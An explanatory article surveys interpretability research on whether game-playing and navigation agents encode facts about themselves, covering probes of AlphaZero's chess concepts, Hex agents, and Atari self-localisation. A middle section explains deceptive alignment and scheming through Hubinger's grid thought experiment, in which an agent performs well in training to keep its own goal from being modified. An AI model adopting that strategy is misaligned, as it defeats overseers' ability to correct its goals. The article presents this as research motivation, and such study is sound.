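# What interpretability studies show about self-related representations in game-playing and navigation agents

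## What counts as an agent representing itself?

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes internally. An agent here is a neural network, together with any attached search or memory, that receives observations and chooses actions. Researchers have applied interpretability methods to agents that play chess, Atari, StarCraft, Dota 2 and Quake, or that find their way through mazes and buildings. Some of the facts encoded in these networks are about the agent itself, such as which side it plays, where it is and how likely it is to win. An encoding of any such fact is a self-related representation.

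A network that encodes its own coordinates on a map has a self-related representation, and so would a network that encodes the fact that engineers are training it. Whether an agent "represents itself" therefore depends on the fact in question and on what counts as evidence that the network encodes it.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

Most game-playing agents of this type learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. In capture the flag, for example, teams try to take their opponents' flag and carry it back to their own base. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of its first-person view, and its network turns that observation into an action, such as a step forward. The game then returns a reward and a new observation. One full run, here a single match, is called an episode.

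The rule that links observations to actions is the policy. It usually gives probabilities: in this situation, 70 per cent forward, 20 per cent left, 10 per cent right. Before training these probabilities are close to arbitrary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine its computations, so that the policy collects more reward over an episode. Later rewards normally count for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the quantity to maximise is

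r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, used a very simple reward to train an agent in rooms from the dungeon game NetHack: +1 for reaching a staircase and −0.001 for every step on the way.

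Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the discounted reward they can expect from the present state if they keep following their current policy. Training compares the result of each step with this estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, the agent steps left and receives no reward, and the estimate for the new state is 0.8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the step was worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is 0.22 more than the original estimate, so training makes that step more probable in similar situations.

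The training program makes all these adjustments from outside the network, using a reward that the network itself need not receive. Some designers do include the reward as an input. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) gave their Quake agent its previous reward alongside the pixels. Even then, the input is a number about the game and doesn't indicate that this number will change the network's weights.

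A network that receives only the current frame has no record of earlier frames. Designers often add a recurrent state, a set of activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) that the network carries from one time step to the next. The recurrent state serves as memory within an episode, so it can hold facts about the current match. The weights persist across episodes and hold the results of training, such as habits formed over thousands of matches.

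In two-player games, the opponent is often a current or earlier copy of the agent, a setup called self-play. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned this way. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined it in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, partly because it had learned without any human games. Because one network plays both sides in self-play, its weights can't determine which side it is on, so the input has to include that information for every position.

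### How a probe reads a fact from activations

To test whether an agent's activations carry a particular fact, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the fact from the activations. They run the trained agent, record its activations along with the true answer from the game engine, fit the probe on some of these records and test it on the rest. A linear probe is limited to a weighted sum of the activations because a more powerful probe might compute a fact that the activations don't already represent.

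This small example uses invented numbers. A network has two units, and a fitted rule uses them to determine the answer to "do I hold the flag?" The rule multiplies unit 1 by 2, subtracts unit 2, and gives "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The table applies the rule to eight new moments from play.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Probe's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
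| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | no | no |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | no | no |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | no | no |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 | no | no |

The probe is right seven times out of eight, or 87.5 per cent. Half the moments are flag moments, so coin-flipping would score 50 per cent, and the activations appear to carry the fact. (A real test would need far more than eight moments.)

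The comparison with chance matters as much as the score. If the agent had held the flag in only one moment out of ten, a probe that always output "no" would have scored 90 per cent without using the activations. Chance accuracy falls as the number of possible answers rises. Immertreu and colleagues used probes to predict the agent's column in a room 15 squares wide, where a random guess is right 6.7 per cent of the time.

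Two other measures recur in this literature. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen yes-case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the table, 15 of the 16 possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.94. For quantities such as distance or material, researchers report R² (r-squared), the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0.

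Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that their agent "has knowledge" of a feature if logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, accurately models the feature from the agent's internal state. This is a weak sense of knowledge, because the information must be present but the agent need not use it. McGrath and colleagues accordingly described their own probing as measuring correlation, not causation.

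A causal intervention goes further by changing activations directly and testing whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the miniature case, the researcher would raise unit 1's activation while the agent is not carrying the flag, then check whether it heads home as a flag carrier would.

### Five kinds of self-related content

An agent might encode five kinds of facts about itself: its side or body, its position and resources, its prospects and next actions, its dispositions as one player among others, and its situation as a system in training. Each inference from one kind to the next needs its own support, though evidence for one is often taken as a step towards another.

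One kind of self-representation concerns which side or body belongs to the agent. In capture the flag, an agent has to treat the red base as the one to raid when it plays for blue, and the blue base when it plays for red. A network can handle this with player-relative coding, which marks bases, pieces or units as "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of red and blue. In an arcade game, the equivalent is knowing which moving object on the screen responds to the controls. An agent's side or body does not determine its location or what it has. For example, a chess network can mark every piece as its own or the opponent's, but the player has no location on the board.

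An agent's position and resources are facts about its present condition, such as its coordinates, its health, and whether it holds the flag. In one experiment by Immertreu and colleagues, the agent saw only the three-by-three block of squares around it, and the researchers excluded the room's outermost squares from the data. On the simplest map, a linear probe on part of the recurrent state still predicted the correct coordinate 54.8 per cent of the time, against 7.7 per cent by chance. So the network kept some information about its position that was not in the current view.

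The paper's abstract calls the result a rudimentary self-model as well as a world model, but its discussion section more carefully leaves distinguishing the two to future research. That caution is right, because "the agent is in column 7" is a fact about both the agent and the room, and a network could store it the same way it stores the location of the staircase. The coordinate also doesn't predict how well the agent will do, since column 7 may be a good or a hopeless place to stand depending on where the monsters are.

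Some self-related representations concern the agent's future, including its prospects and next actions. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether their agent's activations encoded the answer to "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" An estimate of the agent's chances of winning is also in this category, and an agent with a value function computes one by design, so researchers don't need a probe to show that it exists.

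Self-representation is easy to overclaim because a value estimate can depend on an agent's dispositions without anything in the network representing them. A value function estimates the reward an agent will collect if it keeps following its current policy, so a reckless agent and a cautious one should assign different values to the same position. The network need not contain a description of the agent's style to do this. Training pushes the estimate towards the rewards that actually followed such positions, and the agent's style has already shaped those rewards. Similarly, a network can encode an upcoming move without encoding that it is the sort of player who makes such moves.

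An agent that represented itself as one player among others, with its own dispositions, would have a self-model in the sense that matters for the rest of the subject. It would encode something like "I am poor at long range and my teammate is not", and could use this to decide who should take the shot. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines a robot butler that must understand its own capabilities to judge which tasks it can do. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue more generally in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that a policy choosing between courses of action would benefit from understanding its own capabilities.

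The fact that an agent would benefit from representing itself does not show that it does, and behaviour alone cannot settle the question. An agent that never attempts long shots may encode its own weakness at them, or training may have made the action improbable after many misses. Better evidence would be an encoding of the agent's tendencies that stays stable across situations and that the agent uses to predict its own behaviour, much as it might predict another player's.

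Even a full self-model of this kind might cover only the agent's strengths, habits and rivals in the game, and nothing about weights, rewards or engineers. Training awareness is a representation of the fact that one is being trained, or of how training works. A thought experiment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, shows what training awareness adds. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The training program rewards it for reaching corner A, but the agent has acquired the goal of reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible. The program can modify the agent only after the first two of five episodes. If the agent goes to B at once, the program changes its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, it avoids modification and can reach B in all three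 remaining episodes.

The agent can only arrive at this strategy if it encodes that its current actions affect whether its goal survives and that the modifications will stop. Neither fact appears on the grid, and Hubinger and colleagues stipulate that the agent has both. A probe could perfectly recover the agent's position, goal and next move without showing whether it encodes these facts. The required knowledge can be fairly limited, however. On their account, the agent must model the pressure it is under and have some model of the objective behind that pressure, but it need not infer that a training program exists.

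Richer forms of self-representation are called situational awareness. Carlsmith divides the information involved into general knowledge of the world, including how machine learning works, and "self-locating" information about what kind of system the model itself is and what reward signal it is being trained on. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, similarly distinguishes third-party from first-party understanding. A language model may describe reinforcement learning correctly without applying any of it to itself. Ngo and colleagues treat situational awareness as a matter of degree that can be tested behaviourally, and warn against confusing it with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

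### Why researchers ask

Interest in this last kind of content comes largely from arguments about deception. Hubinger and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" for the strategy in the grid example, in which an agent performs well in training so that training will leave its own, different goal intact. For this to happen, they say, the agent must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its weights, expect the threat of modification to end, and be able to model that a selection process is favouring a particular objective. Carlsmith, who uses "scheming" for performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, also lists situational awareness as a prerequisite. Neither argument applies to an agent that represents nothing about its own training, and writers often cite game-playing systems as agents of that type. José Luis Ricón, on his blog Nintil, contrasts systems that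 can act on the world at large with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose "world is limited to a Go board". He also quotes a scale of situational awareness that the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2022. She put the simple programs that control video game characters at the lowest extreme, because they show no awareness of a world outside the game or of having human designers.

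## What did probing AlphaZero find about its own side in chess?

Like AlphaGo's network, AlphaZero's receives little beyond a board position. A chess position still contains many facts about the player to move, such as their material and whether their king is in danger. McGrath and colleagues tested the network for 209 chess concepts in 2021, many of them facts of this kind, and published a revised version in PNAS in 2022. Their probes recovered a good deal about the resources and prospects of the player to move, but the distinction between the two sides came from the people who designed the input.

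### The input already marks "mine" and "the opponent's"

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move. The search uses the network to evaluate many possible continuations before AlphaZero picks a move. McGrath and colleagues studied only the network, so their results concern what it computes from a position without search.

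The network receives the position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids with one cell per square. The first twelve grids contain only zeros and ones. Six show the locations of the king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns of the side to play, and six show the same for the opposing side. Further grids give the colour of the side to play, both players' castling rights, repeated positions and two move counters. The standard input also includes the seven preceding positions, which brings the stack to 119 grids.

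When Black is to move, the program also rotates the board so that the player to move is always at the same edge. For example, a white rook on a1, the corner square to White's left, appears on a1 in the grid for the playing side's rooks on White's turn, but on h8, the opposite corner, in the grid for the opposing side's rooks on Black's turn.

AlphaZero's input is already coded relative to the player, so the network does not have to learn this coding. A probe that found "my rook" in the activations would mostly confirm that the network had kept what its designers supplied. The network does keep some of this information. McGrath and colleagues followed one activation through all 20 of the network's successive blocks, and it responded to the opponent's central pawns in every block.

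"Mine" also refers to whichever side is about to move, which may not be the side AlphaZero is playing. Suppose AlphaZero is playing White and its search considers the position after a move by White. The network evaluates that position from Black's perspective, so a value of 0.6 is good for Black and bad for White. The "own side" in the network's input therefore changes at every move, even within a single search, and nothing in the input indicates that the search is for White.

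### How the probes worked

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. One concept returns 1 if the playing side has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 if it doesn't. Another, "mobility", scores how freely the playing side's pieces can move compared with the opponent's. The team took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess engine that judges positions by rules human programmers wrote, and created another 116 themselves. Many of these have separate "mine" and "opponent" versions, and often a third that gives the difference.

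The team drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. They fitted the probes for numerical concepts on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that half the answers were yes. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, so any improvement in a probe at a later checkpoint had to come from the network and not from a change in the games.

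Each block outputs 16,384 activations, enough for an unrestricted linear probe to fit accidents in the data. The team therefore chose the probe's weights to minimise, in essence,

mean squared error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where λ sets how much the probe "pays" for its weights. This penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to find the concept in a small share of the activations. The team fitted a separate probe for every concept, block and checkpoint, which shows where in the network and when in training each concept becomes readable. They scored numerical concepts by r² and yes-or-no concepts by 2 × accuracy − 1. On that second scale, guessing gives 0 and 90 per cent accuracy gives 0.8.

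McGrath and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, they fitted the probe to the raw input instead of the activations, to see whether the network's computation had made the concept easier to read. In the other, they replaced the concept with random numbers, which a sound probe should fail to predict. In the journal version, they report that the probe scored zero everywhere on the random numbers, and they add the untrained network, with its random weights, as another baseline. Many concepts score low on both the untrained network and the raw input, so the later rise in their scores reflects something the network learned.

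### Resources and standing

The broadest concept was Stockfish's total score, which estimates how much better one player's position is than the other's. Probe accuracy was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 of the million training steps, and levelled off at 128,000. In networks trained for at least 64,000 steps, probes predicted the score with an r² above 0.75 from block 10 onwards. Probes could also predict many other concepts from around 32,000 steps, and accuracy typically improved little beyond block 10. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

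About halfway through the network, a fairly small set of activations carries a good estimate of how well the player to move is doing. McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05 per cent of positions where the probe's errors were largest. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to account for some captures in advance. The probe seems to have picked up these expected captures, even though its training labels left them out.

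Probing for material shows that AlphaZero combines information from the board into a fact about its own side. McGrath and colleagues use a simple measure of material that counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A probe can read either player's total from the raw input, but it can read the difference between the totals only from the trained network, and more easily from deeper blocks. The subtraction is trivial, but a sparse probe can't collect evidence from all over the board, so they infer that the trained network encodes the difference compactly. The network has turned the piece positions in its input into something close to a measure of how far ahead its own side is.

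Stockfish's own material score, which also adjusts for features of the position, shows a different pattern. In well-trained networks, probes predict it best from an early block, and their accuracy drops sharply in later ones. The same is true of the scores for threats and for imbalance, which compares the two sides' mix of pieces. The later blocks may use the information and then discard it, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The threats score also becomes harder to predict late in training, as AlphaZero gets stronger. AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, whose score the probe is trained to predict.

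Some concepts never became readable, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's only bishop. Probe scores for a few stayed near zero throughout, and pawn concepts were over-represented among the failures. The probe's sparsity may partly explain this, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces and the probe is penalised for each extra weight. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that has one activation per square for "I can capture the queen here". A sparse probe might keep only the squares where such captures are common and miss the others, although the network encodes them all.

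### Threats against the playing side

One of the more accurate probes predicted whether the opponent could checkmate the playing side in one move if it were the opponent's turn instead. To answer this hypothetical question, a network has to work out the opponent's available moves and how at least some of them would affect the playing side's king.

Accuracy on this concept, which the team labelled has_mate_threat, rose throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes the opponent's potential moves and their consequences, and that it performs at least one move of look-ahead without help from the search. (Work on longer look-ahead has concentrated on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero.)

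Non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that needs no labelled concepts, gave supporting evidence. It breaks a block's activations into a chosen number of recurring patterns, here 36 per block. Some patterns matched the squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, and others matched the opponent's diagonal moves. In the first block these patterns covered moves of at most three squares, and longer moves appeared deeper in the network. A pattern in block 3 matched the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. The researchers based these interpretations on examples and consider them provisional until they are tested quantitatively. Most patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained.

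The probe for mate threats supports the claim that the network encodes danger to the side to move. However, a spectator could work out the same threat from the board, and the network uses the same weights to compute it for White and Black. The opponent's possible moves follow from the rules of chess, whoever the opponent is. The probe therefore doesn't support the stronger claim that the network encodes anything about a particular opponent, or about itself as a particular player.

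### How the value estimate changed during training

McGrath and colleagues also wanted to know which chess concepts best account for the network's value output. At each checkpoint they fitted the formula

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where the c's are concept scores, the w's are fitted weights, b is a constant, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

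In the simplest version, the c's were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. As an invented example, suppose the fitted weights were 0.1 for a pawn and 0.3 for a knight, with b = 0. A player who is a knight up and a pawn down would get tanh(0.3 − 0.1), or about 0.20, a slight advantage. The real weights moved close to the values in chess manuals after about 128,000 training steps.

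The team then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that their weights could be compared. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps. King safety, mobility and threats gained weight from 32,000 steps, around the time probes could first read many of these concepts accurately. Space, a measure of the safe central squares available to a player's minor pieces, gained only a little weight, late in training. Imbalance received a small negative weight that made almost no difference.

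Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached a similar conclusion by comparing successive checkpoints, using 100 games from each pairing, before he saw the other results. In his view, the 16,000-step version evaluated material crudely. The 32,000-step version had largely corrected this, but it still underestimated the 64,000-step version's attacks and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would work.

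McGrath and colleagues treat the fitted weights as a surrogate for AlphaZero's "style", but the network need not encode that style or use it in its estimates. For example, the version trained for 32,000 steps produced value estimates that were too optimistic about its own attacks, as Kramnik saw from its play. If the network had encoded this tendency to overrate its attacks and used that information, it would have lowered the estimates.

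### What an agent encodes and what it uses

Apart from the value output, most of these findings concern information present in the network, without testing whether AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) directly compared the information an AlphaZero agent represents with the information it uses in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge of the board to the bottom, and the other tries to connect left to right. The team examined an agent for a 9 × 9 board at 21 points in its training.

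The researchers chose nine concepts from guides for human Hex players. The simplest is the bridge, a pair of one player's pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would join the pair. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can fill the other, so the two pieces are effectively connected. The concepts also include "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them.

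To test whether the network encodes a concept, the researchers built about 2,500 boards with and without it and fitted a linear probe to each layer. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves the information but leaves patterns that mean nothing in Hex. They reported by how much the probe on the real boards outperformed the probe on the scrambled ones.

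To test whether the agent uses a concept, researchers built 100 boards on which only the right reply would save the game. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent must fill the other or lose. In the dead-cell test, the agent passed the test if it left the dead cells empty for the rest of the game.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven of the concepts that help a player connect. Its play began to improve about halfway through training, generally before the probes did. The search also passed the tests earlier than the network did when choosing moves without search. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds the winning replies first, and that the network learns the concept later because it is trained to match the search's choices. An agent's play can therefore reflect its own connections before a linear probe can detect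 them in its network.

Results for dead cells were worse on both measures. Even at the end of training, the agent made pointless moves into them in 25 per cent of the tests, probably because its training rewards a win equally however long it takes. In one position that the agent had almost won, most moves had an estimated value above 0.98, and the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Its estimate of its own prospects reflects whether it will win but contains almost no information about how soon.

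The study also includes a small finding about how an agent's side can shape its encoding of the board. Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights that the network assigns to the current player's piece on each cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, cells with similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board, although the network's design doesn't specify which cells touch. The exception was along the player's own edges, where cells two apart also had similar weights. This fits the rules of Hex, in which a player's own edge connects the pieces that touch it. The network had apparently learned the board's layout partly in terms of what the current player is trying to connect.

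Lovering and colleagues did not test whether encoding a concept causes the agent to use it. For example, they did not check whether the agent mishandles a bridge on boards where the probe fails to find one.

### Concepts drawn from AlphaZero's own choices

A causal test of this kind appears in later work on chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They had no labels for such concepts, so they took their evidence from the search. From a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. The team looked for a direction in the network's activations that scores higher along the preferred line:

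v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the two lines

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines, respectively, and v is the concept vector, a list of weights like those of a linear probe. Among the vectors that satisfy these conditions, the method picks the one with the smallest total weight. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

The journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, adds that the team applies the inequality at every second step if a concept is relevant only to the playing side. The player to move changes at each step, and so does the side that "mine" refers to. To follow one player's plan through a line, the researchers therefore have to pick out that player's turns themselves.

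Most of the candidate vectors failed the next two checks. The team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified each concept, then tested whether the weaker version chose the same moves as the full version in new positions. This check removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The team then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because positions from human games accounted for those vectors at least as well as positions from AlphaZero's games.

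One surviving concept involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In an example position, AlphaZero puts a bishop where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square a grandmaster would have chosen straight away. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough that White can later sacrifice the queen in one critical line.

Four grandmasters attempted puzzles based on such concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each percentage is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles, and the second set may have differed from the first in difficulty. The result gives some reason to think people can learn the concepts, but it is not strong evidence about what the network encodes.

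Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether AlphaZero's choice of move depends on concept vectors. They took puzzles with established strategic themes, 100 positions per theme, and found a vector for each theme. They then shifted the network's activations slightly towards the vector and counted how often AlphaZero's preferred move was a correct solution. The shift could raise the success rate, most of all for the vectors that had done best on held-out data, so the choice of move depends on these vectors to some extent. Because the themes came from human chess, the experiment does not establish the same for the newly discovered concepts.

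### Self-related facts outside the concept list

Of the five kinds of self-related content, these studies cover resources and prospects best. Material, bishop pairs and passed pawns are resources, while the total score and the threat of mate concern prospects. Every "mine" concept depends on which side the player is on, which is already given in the input.

A less obvious gap is whether AlphaZero represents its own next move. McGrath and colleagues did include concepts about whether a capture happens on a given square on the next move, but the labels record what happened in human games. A successful probe would show that AlphaZero's activations help to predict the human player's move, which might differ from the one AlphaZero would have played. The vectors that Schut and colleagues found come closer, since they separate lines that AlphaZero's search prefers from lines that it rejects. But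 they represent what is attractive about a line, which falls short of encoding the move AlphaZero will play.

None of the 209 concepts concerns AlphaZero's own tendencies as a player. A researcher could test whether the network represents one such tendency by marking the positions where the search overturns its first choice of move, then training a probe to predict those positions from the network's activations. If the probe succeeded, the activations would contain some information about where the network's first choice tends to be wrong. That information might only reflect how complicated the position is, so the researcher would have to control for difficulty.

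No concept on the list concerns training either, and this kind of probing could not easily include one. Each concept is a function of the chess position, but the number of steps a network has trained for is the same in every position, so there is no variation to predict and r² has no meaning. Pooling activations from several checkpoints would create some variation, but a probe could then tell the checkpoints apart by the side effects of their different weights, even if none of them encoded how long it had trained. The search-based method has the same limitation because it looks for features that differ between a preferred line and a rejected one, and the facts about AlphaZero's training are identical in both.

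## Do Atari agents single out the object they control?

AlphaZero's input labels every piece as the player's or the opponent's, but an Atari agent receives only the screen's pixels. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a road full of cars, and nothing in the image marks the chicken as the object that responds to the joystick.

A network that plays an Atari game well might work out which object it controls by relating its actions to changes on the screen, or it might just learn what that object looks like. In Pong, a table-tennis game with two paddles, the agent always controls the right-hand one, so the network can learn to link good moves to that paddle without working out which one it controls. The two kinds of agent could play equally well until someone switched the controls to the left-hand paddle.

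### The parts of the screen that respond to an action

Contingency awareness is the recognition that some of what one observes depends on one's own actions. Psychologists consider it an important step in infant development. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, gave the idea a precise meaning for video games. A pixel belongs to the contingent region if its colour in the next frame depends on the action the agent takes now:

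C(h) = all pixels (x, y) where oᵃ(x, y) ≠ oᵇ(x, y) for some pair of actions a and b

Here h is the history of the game so far, and oᵃ(x, y) is the colour of the pixel in the frame that follows action a. This is easy to compute with an Atari emulator, because the researcher can save the game, try an action, restore the saved game and try another. In Freeway, the choice of action changes where the chicken is in the next frame but not where the cars are.

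The contingent region covers whatever the agent controls, which may be more than its body. A missile counts if the agent can affect it, even far from the ship. In Asterix, the region included the icons that show how many lives remain. In side-scrolling and first-person games, much of the screen can change with a single action because the whole view moves.

Bellemare and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the contingent region from the colours around each location in the current and previous frames. Its accuracy averaged 96.9 per cent across 51 games, but even a poor model can have high accuracy if most of the screen doesn't respond to the agent. Precision, the share of flagged locations that were contingent, averaged 0.40, and recall, the share of contingent locations that the model flagged, averaged 0.57. The researchers attribute these low scores to the coarse five-by-five-pixel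 blocks they used, and report that the model found the region around the player's character in every game that has one.

They then tracked the character's position, assuming smooth movement, and added it to the inputs of a basic learning agent. With one set of visual features, this significantly improved scores in 17 of 46 test games and worsened them in 7. With another set, it improved scores in 22 and worsened them in 6. Knowing its character's position can evidently help an agent, but here a separate program found that position and gave it to the agent.

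### Predicting the action from the change between frames

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found the controlled object by training a network to predict, from two consecutive frames, which action the agent took between them. This method doesn't require saving and restoring the game. Nobody has to label the object's location either, because the training program already records each action.

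The network divides the screen into a 9 × 9 grid. For each cell, it uses the cell's present appearance and how it has changed to give every possible action a score. It also gives each cell an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The prediction depends on the weighted total:

score for action a = Σ α(i, j) × e(i, j, a)

where α(i, j) is the attention weight of the cell in position (i, j), and e(i, j, a) is that cell's score for action a.

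Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent moved up. The cell with the chicken has a score of 3 for "up" and 0 for "stay", while a cell with a car has 0.5 for both because the car's movement doesn't indicate which action the agent took. With 0.9 of the attention on the chicken and 0.1 on the car, the totals are 2.75 for "up" and 0.05 for "stay". If the weights were reversed, the totals would be 0.75 and 0.45, a much less confident prediction. Training therefore moves attention towards the chicken.

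This signal disappears when actions have no effect, such as when the character in Montezuma's Revenge is mid-jump. Choi and colleagues added a training term that encourages the network to spread its attention in such cases. They also trained each cell to predict the action separately, so that the network could keep learning when its attention was in the wrong place.

The grid cell with the most attention served as the estimate of the character's position. In four games, this estimate was typically one or two cells away from the true position recorded in the game's memory. Two cells picked at random from such a grid would be between four and five cells apart on average. The error rose when the agent entered a new room in Montezuma's Revenge, then quickly fell again.

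The estimated location was useful for exploration. Choi and colleagues gave the agent a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the same combination of location, type of scene and score so far. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the average score rose from 13 to 6,635, close to the 6,600 reached with the true location. The estimate worked much less well in Private Eye, where the agent scored 5,316 with it and 24,296 with the true location.

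Choi and colleagues call this self-localisation and relate it to self-awareness. However, the network that finds the character is separate from the policy network, which chooses the actions. The first network affects the policy only through the bonus, and the policy network never receives the estimated location. The policy network may also have learned to find the character, but the first network's success is not evidence that it did.

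### Can a probe find the agent's location?

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, created labels that let researchers probe directly for the character's location. An Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, where games store facts such as the positions of objects. The team consulted annotated program code for 22 games to find out which byte holds which fact. One category of label, agent localisation, covers the horizontal or vertical position of any object that the player's actions control.

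The team mainly tested encoders, networks that turn a frame into a list of activations but do not choose actions. Their own method, ST-DIM, trains an encoder to recognise which frames are consecutive, partly by matching small patches of the image. It uses no rewards or actions. A linear probe then classified each byte as one of 256 possible values. The scores below are for the agent's location. They are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

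| Source of the prediction | Frames from random play | Frames from a trained agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ST-DIM encoder | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Encoder trained on the labels | 0.81 | 0.83 |

A probe can recover some information about the location even from an untrained encoder, because the encoder's output retains enough of the image. The probe does considerably better with an encoder trained using ST-DIM, but not as well as with one trained on the correct locations.

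ST-DIM does not appear to single out the controlled object. In Boxing, where two boxers fight in a ring seen from above, the probe scored 0.56 for the horizontal position of the player's boxer, which the researchers labelled "agent", and 0.51 for the opponent's. The vertical scores were 0.37 and 0.38. Similar scores are to be expected, because the encoder never receives the actions and so has no evidence about which boxer they control.

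Anand and colleagues also probed networks that do choose actions. They trained agents on each game for 50 million steps with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested all the labels together. The average probe score was 0.27 for the trained agents and 0.38 for an untrained network. The trained agents' score was lower in 20 of the 22 games, the same in Asteroids and higher only in Tennis.

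Some of these agents had learned very little, including the one for Montezuma's Revenge, which never scored a point. But the Pong agent won by an average of 21 points, the maximum, and its probe score was only 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the untrained network. The Boxing agent averaged 93 points, and its probe score was 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the untrained network.

A skilled Pong player must respond in some way to where its paddle is, so these low scores probably reflect what the probe is trained to predict. To play well, a network may need only the difference between the paddle's height and the height at which the ball will arrive. If it keeps that difference and discards both absolute positions, a probe for the paddle's exact coordinate will fail. The network might also store the position in a form that a linear probe can't read. Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary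 and give no separate score for the agent's location in these networks.

### What the policy and the value estimate depend on

Another approach is to alter part of the image and measure how much the agent's output changes. The result is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that matter most to the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small area of the current frame at a time and calculated

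S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I is the original frame, I′ is the same frame blurred around point (i, j), and π is the list of scores the network gives to the possible actions. They made a second map in the same way for the value estimate. In this literature the part of the network that produces the policy is the actor, and the part that estimates value is the critic.

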